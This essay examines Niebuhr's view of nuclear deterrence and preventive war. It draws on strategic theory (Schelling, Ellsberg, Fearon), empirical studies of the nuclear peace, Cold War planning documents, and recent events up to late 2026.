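Niebuhr thinks a policy may be necessary and still leave the people who chose it guilty, and he denies that any argument can remove that guilt. Ramsey wanted a threat that a country could carry out with a clear conscience, and Kavka wanted to show that forming the intention to carry out a threat could be right. Walzer comes closest to Niebuhr's view when he says that the bomber crews acted well and killed unjustly.

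The reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls it "intellectual suicide" to say that something is wrong but you have to do it. That is too harsh on Niebuhr if by "guilt" he means that the victims would have a just complaint even against a government with no better choice. Nye, who quotes Isaiah Berlin on the possibility of tragedy in human life, similarly says dirty hands are better than "a purity that leads to having no hands at all". But Niebuhr then has to show that the government had no better choice. He says the allies depended on the threat, but he never compares the risks of keeping it with the risks of giving it up.

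Grisez holds that nobody faces a situation with only evil options unless he has already sinned or is mistaken, and that a competent adviser can always find an upright course. In his view, if a country disarms and the Soviet Union conquers its allies, the Soviet Union has done the evil. Niebuhr, by contrast, thinks a strong country that disavows its responsibilities may incur "even more grievous guilt" than one that uses its power. Grisez's rule is clearer, but under it the allies would suffer so that another country could keep a good conscience.

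Anscombe's criticism of pacifism also bears on Niebuhr. She argued that pacifists had taught people to see no difference between shedding innocent blood and shedding any blood, so that people who thought war unavoidable "set no limits to it". Niebuhr was no pacifist, but he says that the bomb "perfectly embodies" the moral ambiguity of all physical warfare, which blurs the distinction she was defending. He does reject the idea that a good cause justifies any weapon, but he offers no test for which weapons it cannot justify.

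The argument therefore depends heavily on his premise that nations, unlike some individuals, cannot prefer "a noble death" to a morally ambiguous survival. The premise is plausible as a generalization about governments, though he offers no cases. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, but this is only weak evidence against him because it did not face destruction when it disarmed. Niebuhr himself writes in chapter 1 that Americans are right to prefer death to the loss of their individual liberties. He may have been thinking of soldiers rather than the whole nation, since he mentions some soldiers shortly afterward.

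Niebuhr's premise also makes disarmament sound like martyrdom, when it might have looked more like surrender. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez expected a disarmed West to lose its freedom, but Poland and Czechoslovakia had lost theirs without ceasing to exist. A nation that gave up the bomb and submitted to Soviet demands would be choosing a morally ambiguous survival, since it would be abandoning its allies.

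Niebuhr's premise supports making the threat better than it supports carrying it out. Anthony Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that striking back after a nuclear attack would not serve even a country's self-interest. But once both sides had large arsenals, even the threat put national survival at risk. *The Nuclear Reality*, a 1982 article in the Christian Century, makes this point through its narrator, an army chaplain. In 1980 he had quoted Niebuhr against Christians who wanted "to live in history without sinning", but two years later he thought the question was whether people were going to live in history at all. Niebuhr partly anticipated this in *Irony*, where he warned that the bomb might secure survival in a world where "it might be better not to be alive".

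Niebuhr concedes that individuals can refuse to survive on such terms, even if nations cannot. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez expected governments to ignore their conclusion and addressed it to individuals. They thought that politicians, submarine commanders and ordinary citizens each had a duty to stop cooperating with the deterrent. If enough of them did, the nation could no longer make the threat, so Niebuhr's claim about what nations can do is partly a prediction that most people will cooperate.

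## Does the threat prevent war or make it more likely?

In chapter 1 of *Irony*, Niebuhr writes that the West may make the conflict "the more inevitable" by threatening to use atomic bombs, yet cannot abandon the threat. In the preface, he warns more generally that security turns into insecurity when people rely on it too much. He does not explain either claim or say how much reliance is too much. Over the next decade, economists and strategists, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, described more exactly how a nuclear threat could prevent or start a war.

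### When a threat deters

A government that is thinking of attacking has to weigh what it would gain against what retaliation would cost. If p is the chance that the victim retaliates, C is the cost of the retaliation and G is the gain from attacking, the threat deters when

p × C > G

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from attacking and lose 100 if the other side retaliated. He will hold back if he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10%. If he would lose 1,000, a chance above 1% is enough. Nuclear weapons make the loss so large that even a doubtful threat may work. Nye compares them to a crystal ball, and suggests that the leaders of 1914 might not have gone to war if they could have seen 1918 in one. He also reports that in 1962 even the slightest prospect of nuclear war deterred President Kennedy, although the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

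The chance still has to be above zero, which is a problem for a country whose enemy could retaliate. Few people would believe that it would deliberately destroy itself over a distant ally. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, answered that a country can threaten to run a risk instead. If you are in a boat with someone and say you will tip it over unless he rows, he won't believe you. If you start rocking it, he may row. But the rocking has to put the boat in real danger, because talk alone won't convince him.

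Schelling called this brinkmanship, and compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper, on which nobody knows exactly how likely he is to slip. The risk is real because governments do not fully control what they do in a crisis. They act on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings, and a decision may depend on who happens to be present. Schelling also warned that too much risk would defeat the threat's purpose, because war could break out before the enemy had time to comply.

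This helps make sense of Niebuhr's first claim. During a crisis, a government may restrain its enemy by making war more likely for a while. Niebuhr presented this danger as something that might accompany the threat, but Schelling saw it as part of how the threat worked.

### How fear can start a war

The condition above assumes that a government which does not attack will be left in peace, but rivals who fear each other cannot count on that. When one state arms to defend itself, its neighbors often cannot tell that its aims are only defensive, so they arm too, and all of them may end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, though Niebuhr had already observed it in France's treatment of Germany. It explains arms races better than it explains wars, since a government can fear its rival for decades without seeing any benefit in attacking.

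Fear is more dangerous when whoever strikes first has an advantage. Schelling imagines a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the owner is about to shoot, or that the owner expects him to shoot, and either man could fire in self-defense. Schelling calls this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A temptation to strike first that is too small by itself to make either side attack might grow as each considers what the other is afraid of.

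Schelling asked whether this could trap two rational people. He tried listing the probability that the other side wants to attack, the probability that it thinks we want to, and so on, and combining them. He rejected this method because no rule generates the later probabilities, so each has to be guessed separately. He still thought people might sense that a situation was explosive and "respond by exploding".

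Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist and later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, offered a simpler test in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He asked how likely an enemy attack must seem to a government before it prefers to strike first, and called this probability the "critical risk". If peace counts as zero loss, the critical risk is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

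| Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | A side strikes if it thinks an enemy attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 45 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 50 | It never gains by striking first |

A government would rarely think an attack more than 50% likely. In a bad crisis, though, an ambiguous radar report might raise its estimate above 10%. In that case, two governments that both wanted peace could still fight.

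A government also becomes harder to deter when its situation without a nuclear war gets worse, even if nobody's weapons have changed. Ellsberg pointed out that it might be losing a limited war, or facing an uprising or the collapse of an alliance. If carrying on without a nuclear war already means a loss of 3, striking first adds only 2 to that loss and being struck first adds 7, so the 50% threshold in the first row falls to about 29%.

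### Why submarines are safer than exposed missiles

The last two rows of the table describe an enemy whose weapons would survive a surprise attack. Striking first then gains very little, because the enemy can retaliate almost as heavily as if it had struck first. Ellsberg recommended weapons that were hard to destroy but did not make a first strike much more effective, such as submarines, mobile missiles and missiles in hardened sites.

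Secure forces also help the side that owns them, because it can wait to find out whether a warning is real. In his 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling asked for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

Ellsberg compared such weapons with a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add a great deal to an American first strike but little to retaliation, because a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them on the ground. Anyone who assumed that more missiles meant more damage to the Soviet Union, and so better deterrence, could still think the plan sensible.

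Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the missiles arrive the Soviet Union would lose 40 by striking first and 50 by being struck first, so its threshold is 80%. The missiles raise these losses to 42 and 70. Both outcomes are now worse for the Soviet Union, but its threshold has fallen to 60%. It also has more reason to suspect an American attack, because the United States would gain more from one. The United States did station missiles of roughly this kind in Turkey, and quietly removed them as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis.

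This illustrates Niebuhr's second claim well, and it fits his definition of irony better than the bomb does. The planners would unknowingly be making their country less safe because of a flaw in their own idea of safety. But Ellsberg's analysis narrows the claim. A country can rely as heavily on submarines as on exposed missiles, yet submarines give neither side much reason to strike first, so the kind of weapon may matter more than how heavily a country relies on it.

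### Smaller wars

If secure weapons make each side confident that the other will not start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a smaller one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the best-known statement of it in the 1960s. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of nuclear retaliation against a border raid is close to zero, because nobody expects a government to answer a raid by starting a war that would destroy it.

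*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) finds the reverse of this paradox in a mathematical model, where an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons "dramatically decreases" the probability of conventional war. Governments avoid small fights that could easily turn nuclear. So a measure that makes nuclear war less likely may make conventional war more likely, and whether the measure is worthwhile depends on how much each risk changes.

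India and Pakistan are the usual example. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and fought India for control of the heights around Kargil. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling*, which examines the conflicts of 2025, argues that nuclear weapons once protected the status quo but now embolden states to keep using limited conventional force.

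Both cases fit the paradox, since nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting but may have kept it small. Neither case shows that the weapons caused the fighting. India and Pakistan had fought three wars before 1998, including two over Kashmir.

### Counting wars

Political scientists have looked for a general pattern by comparing how often pairs of states fought each year when both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, adjusting for other differences between the pairs. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Robert Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. He took his results as support for the stability-instability paradox.

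Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, studied the same question using methods they considered more appropriate. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were neither more nor less prone to smaller conflicts. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, which is hard to believe. Statistical models can produce a figure that large when a group contains no wars, or almost none, because the data then set no lower limit on the odds of war.

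A study that finds war "not significantly less likely" could easily have missed a moderate effect of nuclear weapons, because there are so few serious rivalries to examine. The nine states that have nuclear weapons today make only 36 pairs, and many of those pairs, such as Britain and France, have had nothing to fight about for a long time. With so few cases, even the decision to count Kargil as a war can greatly affect the result.

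Both studies found more conflict when only one state had the bomb, though Bell and Miller found an increase only in low-level conflict. They think this is because states expand their interests after getting the weapon. Niebuhr would probably have recognized this, since he thought people's desires grow with their means. But governments often build nuclear weapons because they already have dangerous enemies, so those existing quarrels may explain part of the extra conflict.

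Nuclear powers can also fight each other through proxies. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked these indirect conflicts. When they included them, they found that two nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. This is some of the better evidence for the paradox, and it means that counting only direct wars makes nuclear deterrence look more peaceful than it has been.

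### Three near misses

Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and one in two, though Nye cautions that Kennedy did not necessarily mean an unlimited nuclear war. At the height of the crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the best-known account, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

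The other two incidents were false alarms. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

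All three dangers existed because the two countries were threatening each other with nuclear weapons, which supports what Niebuhr said about the threat. But fear of nuclear war helped end the Cuban crisis by giving both leaders a strong reason to compromise. In 1979 the United States also had missile submarines that would have survived a surprise attack, so its officers could take a few minutes to check the warning.

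In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz disagreed about how to interpret such a record. Waltz, a leading realist, argued that nuclear weapons make almost any government careful, because nobody can mistake how destructive a nuclear war would be. The political science site Good Authority explains that optimists like him cite China. American and Soviet leaders thought Mao so dangerous that they considered attacking China to keep him from getting the bomb, but Chinese foreign policy arguably became more cautious once he had it.

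Sagan replied that governments rely on military organizations to handle their nuclear weapons, and that these organizations follow fixed routines and have reasons to hide their mistakes. They can therefore cause a war that no leader wants. Near misses are good evidence for this view, though in each one someone also caught the error. Waltz's argument seems stronger for deliberate attacks, where the deterrence condition applies fairly well, but it applies much less to errors such as a false alarm from a faulty satellite.

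### How much can years of peace prove?

Since the Soviet test of 1949, the world has gone 77 years with at least two nuclear powers and no nuclear war. This record is encouraging but weak evidence that the risk is low. If nuclear war has the same chance r of happening each year, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years | Chance of none in 77 years |
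|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 93% |
| 1% | 39% | 46% |
| 3% | 78% | 10% |
| 5% | 92% | 2% |

A yearly risk of 5% now looks unlikely, because 77 peaceful years would have taken a great deal of luck. But a peaceful stretch that long is only about twice as probable with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%. Someone who thought those two risks equally plausible in 1949 should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that the risk is 1%. The record is even weaker evidence on whether the risk is as low as one in ten thousand a year, the break-even point in the earlier invented example about the morality of deterrence.

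Nye objects to calculations that treat each year like a separate flip of a coin. He thinks nuclear risks are more like loaded dice, because what happens on one throw can change the next. In his view, war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments. He is right that the yearly risk varies, and that people can lower it. (He is wrong about one of the sums he discusses, in which a 1% risk every forty years supposedly becomes 99% after eight thousand years. The answer is about 87%.)

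Because the risk of war varies from year to year, a few crises may account for most of the danger. A single year with a 30% chance of war adds more risk than three centuries at 0.1% a year. We can therefore learn little from long quiet periods about how safe the next crisis will be.

Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not show whether nuclear weapons had made war more or less likely overall. We would also need to know how often the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought without them. They might have fought in Berlin, or the memory of the Second World War might have been enough to prevent a war. Niebuhr wrote only that the threat "may" make the conflict more inevitable. The near misses show that he was right to worry, but nobody has shown that the threat increased the total risk of war between the superpowers.

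### Arms control in late 2026

Niebuhr's remark that the West could not abandon the threat is easier to check. No government that controlled its own nuclear weapons and faced a nuclear-armed enemy has given them all up. But governments have reduced the world's total from some fifty thousand warheads at its Cold War peak, according to Nye, to 12,187 in January 2026, SIPRI estimates.

This decline will probably end soon, because SIPRI expects countries to deploy new warheads faster than they dismantle old ones in the coming years. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, held about 9,745 warheads in January, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.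 Advocates of a larger American arsenal cite this growth as their reason. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the great powers' efforts to protect themselves make everyone less secure, which is another instance of the security dilemma.

The United States is also planning a missile-defense system called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. Ellsberg thought planners should judge defenses by their effect on both sides' incentives. A system that could not stop a full Russian attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, so Russia could see it as a reason to fear such a strike.

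New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), blames President Trump for not trying to negotiate a successor and for rejecting President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits in the meantime. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a new kind of arms control that would include China. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conference for the third time in a row.

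On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But they set out no steps toward limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). President Xi softened China's position slightly by not repeating its usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it would join arms control. That morning Trump had told Fox News that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts were hard for him to make.

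Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that the meeting might become a starting point but gave no grounds to expect negotiations soon (Lenta.ru, *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению*, 2026). Kimball wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they talk.

Niebuhr was right that governments would keep the threat, but they have more choice about how far to rely on it than his remark suggests. Washington and Moscow dismantled most of their warheads after the Cold War and could still deter each other. His warning against relying too much on the threat is most convincing where governments add weapons that are easy to destroy or useful mainly for striking first. New START no longer limits the American and Russian arsenals, the two largest.

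## Why did Niebuhr fear preventive war?

Deterrence has no end date, and in chapter 7 of *Irony* Niebuhr worried that Americans would lose patience with it. He warned that they might try to overcome their frustrations "by one final and mighty effort", and said the political term for this was preventive war. A country starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas it starts a preemptive war because it thinks an attack is imminent. Niebuhr did not consider preventive war an immediate temptation in 1952, but he thought it could become one "in the next decade or two".

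### Power without patience

Niebuhr thought Americans were badly prepared for a struggle they could neither win quickly nor leave. Their opportunities had grown for generations, and technology had solved so many of their problems that they expected to manage history the same way. He wrote that European allies feared the inevitable setbacks might drive Americans to hysteria. Having great power made patience even harder, because a nation that feels secure in its strength and virtue may see no need for a "patient chess game" with events.

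Niebuhr expected the real test to come when American military preparations peaked. New weapons would soon make the existing ones obsolete, and the country would have to pay for the whole effort again. Strategists might then "welcome a final joining of the issue".

Hatred of the enemy would add to the danger. Niebuhr complained that politicians constantly had to prove their hatred of communism, and could do so only by giving up the careful judgments they needed to oppose it effectively. In such a mood, the enemy's hostility seems to be "the only fixed fact in an uncertain future", and a government that believes this has little reason to put off war.

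Niebuhr concedes that a democracy cannot "engage in an explicit preventive war", but says that military leaders can "heighten crises to the point where war becomes unavoidable". He gives no example, though he may have been thinking of General MacArthur, whom Truman dismissed in April 1951 for publicly opposing the president's efforts to keep the Korean War limited. The historian Fritz Fischer later described something similar in Germany in 1914, when its leaders wanted war before Russia grew too strong but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first.

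### Officers and officials, 1945–1950

The temptation to wage preventive war was older than Niebuhr suggested. Gentile (2000) shows in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that several senior officers, including Admiral Ralph Ofstie in a classified memo, argued for striking the Soviet Union first while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that offensive measures would be "the only generally effective means of defense".

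The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent this report to Truman and bracketed the paragraphs on striking first so that he could consider them carefully. Defense Secretary James Forrestal attached a letter about legislation that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation," in effect a first strike, to prevent an atomic attack.

General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, similarly argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy America, so destroying that force is "defensive action and not aggression". By this definition, the United States could start a war without being the aggressor. This is much like the Soviet reasoning Niebuhr mocked in chapter 2, that communist states could not be rivals because that would contradict the theory.

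The debate became public in August 1950, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterward, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. On 1 September Truman told the nation that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries", according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950).

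All this happened a few months before Niebuhr's lectures at Northwestern, so it is odd that he thought the temptation was still to come. Perhaps he was judging by official policy, which never changed. Gentile also uses "preventive war" broadly, and some of these proposals were closer to preemption, because they concerned an enemy about to attack. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work H-Diplo/ISSF discussed in a roundtable, also argues that the impulse was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had thought.

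### Why two presidents refused

*NSC 68*, the National Security Council's strategy review of April 1950, sets out the case for preventive war and the reasons for rejecting it. Supporters said that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its army only because that suited it. Some added that free countries could probably mobilize their resources only in the crisis of a war. *NSC 68* calls this "a powerful argument in the light of history".

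NSC-68 rejected preventive war partly on military grounds. An atomic attack would do great damage but probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and its armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. A long war would then destroy the free institutions of Western Europe. NSC-68 also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, making it hard to build a stable order afterward. The paper made an exception for striking at an attack already on its way or about to begin.

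They recommended a rapid military build-up instead. Truman approved the policy only after the Korean War began, and then tripled the defense budget, as *America's Cold Warrior* recounts. They hoped the build-up would give the Soviet system time to change. Niebuhr worried about what strategists would want to do once the build-up was complete.

President Eisenhower faced the question of preventive war again when the Soviet Union acquired hydrogen weapons. In September 1953 he wrote to Dulles that if the arms competition went on indefinitely, its cost might drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. They would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose. This closely resembles the situation Niebuhr had described the year before, although Eisenhower was considering such a war, not recommending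 it.

In the spring of 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs briefed Eisenhower on a plan for "deliberately" precipitating war before the Soviet Union could seriously threaten the American mainland, according to Vermont Public's *Preempt or Prevent*. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, told him this was "contrary to every principle upon which our Nation had been founded". Eisenhower refused. That August he told reporters he wouldn't even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, although he had been briefed on this plan that spring.

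*Basic National Security Policy*, a December 1954 draft by the National Security Council, said the United States and its allies should reject both preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war", which covered both parts of Niebuhr's warning. A bracketed passage added a practical reason, which was that Soviet leaders might feel they had to start a war first if they concluded that the United States was bent on one.

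These refusals are awkward for Niebuhr, because Truman and Ridgway both appealed to a flattering picture of their country as one that did not start wars. A belief in American innocence seems to have helped restrain the country. But Matthews also appealed to American virtue when he proposed starting a war for the sake of peace. The belief that America did not start wars was also inaccurate. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon released, counts James Polk, Abraham Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt among the presidents who acted first. The military case for attacking in 1950 was so weak that it is hard to tell how much the moral objections mattered.

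### The commitment problem

Niebuhr blamed pride, impatience and hatred for the temptation to start a preventive war, but the temptation can arise without any of them. The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known modern account in 1995, arguing that two rational governments might fight because one is growing stronger and cannot commit itself to a bargain it will later be able to break. This is called the commitment problem.

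Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1. The declining state would win a war 70% of the time if it fought now, but only 40% if it fought later. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's chance of winning | 70% | 40% |
| Value of war to the declining state | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Value of war to the rising state | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Declining state's share in any settlement both prefer to war | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

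If the two states could settle the matter permanently today, any division that gave the declining state between 0.6 and 0.8 would be better for both than fighting. But the rising state will later be able to get 0.5 by going to war, so it will then accept no less. That leaves the declining state with at most 0.5 later, while attacking now is worth 0.6. The rising state may sincerely promise never to demand more than it has today, but nobody can hold its future government to that promise. So the declining state attacks, and the war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over.

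Under these assumptions, attacking is worthwhile because the declining state's chance of winning will fall by 30 points, more than the 20 points of damage that war would do to the two sides combined. If war did more than 15 points of damage to each side, attacking would no longer be clearly better than waiting.

American officials reasoned similarly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Negotiations with the Soviet Bloc* (1954) repeated their view that, judging by past Soviet conduct, any disarmament agreement would be "to the serious disadvantage" of American security. Six months later, the National Security Council draft said that only agreements or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, so ruling out agreements seemed to leave only war.

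The government chose to live with the growing Soviet arsenal and deter its use. We can use the model to see why this was reasonable. Suppose that each side would suffer losses of 0.4 in a later war because both would have large nuclear arsenals. The rising state could then get only 0.2 by fighting, even with a 60% chance of winning, so a settlement might leave the declining state with as much as 0.8. Fear of a ruinous war can therefore partly make up for the lack of an enforceable promise. The declining state might still end up with almost nothing, but attacking now is no longer clearly better.

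This suggests that Niebuhr was wrong about the timing. The temptation to start a preventive war should have been strongest around the time he was writing, when the Soviet Union was catching up but could not yet do much damage to the United States. By the 1960s, Soviet retaliation would have been far too destructive.

The model supplements Niebuhr's view more than it competes with it, because governments have to guess the numbers the model uses. A proud government may overestimate its chance of winning, and one that hates its enemy may assume the worst about what that enemy will demand later. Niebuhr thought the Soviet future was less certain than it looked. At the end of chapter 6 he compares communism to the Islamic power that the Crusaders fought, which he says declined mainly through its own corruption, and he asks for the patience "to wait out the long run of history". A strategist in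 1950 who expected Soviet power to keep growing would have been right for decades, but in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up without a war.

### Allies, the United Nations and humility

Since nobody could redistribute power among nations, Niebuhr looked for other ways to restrain the United States. He wanted the decision about war to lie "not with one powerful nation but with a real community of nations", and thought this would also help the Americans who opposed preventive war. He thought the United Nations could make even the strongest democracy defend its policies before world opinion, though he did not expect it to do much to reconcile the two blocs. He also hoped that a more united Europe and the countries of Asia would gain a stronger voice.

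Niebuhr considered humility more important than a sense of justice, because nations are judges in their own case. "A too confident sense of justice always leads to injustice," he wrote. George Kennan had suggested a simpler way to curb American self-righteousness: follow the national interest and admit that Americans knew less about what was good for others. Niebuhr liked the modesty but thought that a country preoccupied with its own interests would become indifferent to everyone else's.

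Allies did have some influence in the early 1950s. *Candor And Korea*, a chapter on Eisenhower's speeches and policies, argues that he took a conciliatory path to the Korean armistice mainly because he feared an open split in NATO. Dulles had conceded in March 1953 that world opinion would not let the United States use an atomic bomb, though he and Eisenhower hoped to change that opinion. Later that year, Dulles (1953) noted that Winston Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, feared the Americans would do something "morally repellant to most of the world". They wanted Washington to wait for public opinion to develop before answering a local attack with atomic weapons.

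But the allies did not have the say in the decision that Niebuhr wanted. A White House memorandum (1954) records Eisenhower's view that if American forces stayed in Europe, the United States must remain free to decide on its own to use atomic weapons.

### Iraq and Iran

Niebuhr's claim that a democracy cannot wage an explicit preventive war looks weaker now. According to an essay republished by Bunk, hardly anyone in the foreign-policy mainstream by 2017 thought a preventive attack on North Korea would be wrong in principle, although Cold War presidents had considered such wars un-American.

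The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the clearest counterexample. President George W. Bush argued openly that the United States could not wait for threats to develop fully and might have to act without knowing when or where an enemy would strike. He called this preemption, but a war against a threat that may appear later is preventive. Congress authorized the use of force by large majorities in October 2002, and about seven in ten Americans supported the invasion when it began. Inspectors later found none of the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that Bush had described.

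Niebuhr can still be right in a narrow sense, since Bush avoided the word "preventive" and accused Iraq of violating United Nations resolutions. But the administration made its preventive argument in public, and a democracy accepted it. In *The Irony of the Bush Doctrine*, Perosi-Doughty applies Niebuhr's ideas to the war and warns of leaders' "blind faith and total self-assurance". The commitment problem offers another explanation, because the administration feared that a nuclear-armed Iraq would be much harder to control. Both explanations may be true, since overconfident leaders were more likely to think the war would be easy.

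The outside checks did not stop the Iraq war in 2003. France and Germany opposed it, but the United States and Britain went ahead without a new Security Council resolution authorizing force.

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites, and nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so the attack was preventive in substance. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale and, as in 2025, Congress had not authorized the attack. Trump spoke of eliminating "imminent threats".

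Leaders in both countries described their actions as answers to an immediate danger, which suggests that democracies still wage preventive war more readily than they admit to it. Niebuhr's worry about leaders who force a war also holds up well, though he was wrong to single out the military. Civilian leaders ordered the attacks on Iraq and Iran, and a general, Ridgway, argued against a preventive war in 1954.

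The June 2025 strikes on Iran also show a weakness in Niebuhr's reliance on allies. He assumed that allies would be more cautious than the United States, as Churchill and Eden were, but Israel struck first and the United States followed. Giving allies real influence over the decision could make war more likely if they fear the enemy more than Washington does.

The model assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, but a larger attack followed the 2025 strikes only eight months later. The United States also had a commitment problem, because it had left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and given Iran good reason to doubt its promises. Both Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could expect to lose little by attacking them. No democracy has yet started the war Niebuhr feared most, a preventive war against a rival that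 could destroy it.

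## Does admitting guilt restrain a nuclear power or excuse it?

Niebuhr wanted Americans to keep the bomb and to admit that relying on it made them guilty. He expected the admission to make them more careful, but several of his critics think it makes them less careful. They argue that a leader who believes he will be guilty whatever he does can conclude that he may as well do what he already meant to do, and can feel serious and honest while doing it.

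### "Soothing doctrines"

Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of American foreign policy, made this charge in a 1987 essay. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Heavy rests the crown*, he calls the ideas that sin taints every achievement and that people must choose evil for the sake of good "soothing doctrines" for those about to take power. He thinks this explains Niebuhr's success. To show what such people really wanted, he cites a secret 1948 document in which George Kennan advised the government to drop "idealistic slogans" and preserve the gap between American wealth and other people's poverty.

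Kennan is an awkward example for Chomsky, because an official who can think purely in terms of power doesn't need a theologian's reassurance. The doctrine would be more useful to leaders with a conscience. Chomsky also quotes Niebuhr's definition of tragedy, not irony. A leader looking for comfort would prefer tragedy because it is more flattering, so Chomsky's objection is strongest against Niebuhr's description of the nuclear threat as a tragic necessity.

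Robert Minto makes the objection more bluntly in *The Schizophrenic Prophet*, published in Open Letters Monthly. He calls *Irony* an argument for "sorrowful thuggery", in which the thug feels miserable but acts no more gently.

The historian William Appleman Williams had a different complaint. According to *William Appleman Williams* (Fogo, 1996), he argued that American leaders since the 1890s had believed that prosperity at home depended on ever-larger markets abroad. They built an informal empire to secure those markets, with a good deal of self-righteousness, and Williams held this policy mainly responsible for the Cold War. According to The Nation's essay *Off Dead Center*, he called Niebuhr the "most sought-after soul sitter for American liberalism" and saw in him a "theology of evasion". If human sinfulness rather than a particular policy caused the conflict, Americans had no policy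 to change and could only regret what had happened.

Williams's history has not held up well. Fogo reports that critics found factual mistakes and selective use of evidence, and thought Williams neglected the role of foreign powers. But Williams's point about sin doesn't depend on his account of the Cold War.

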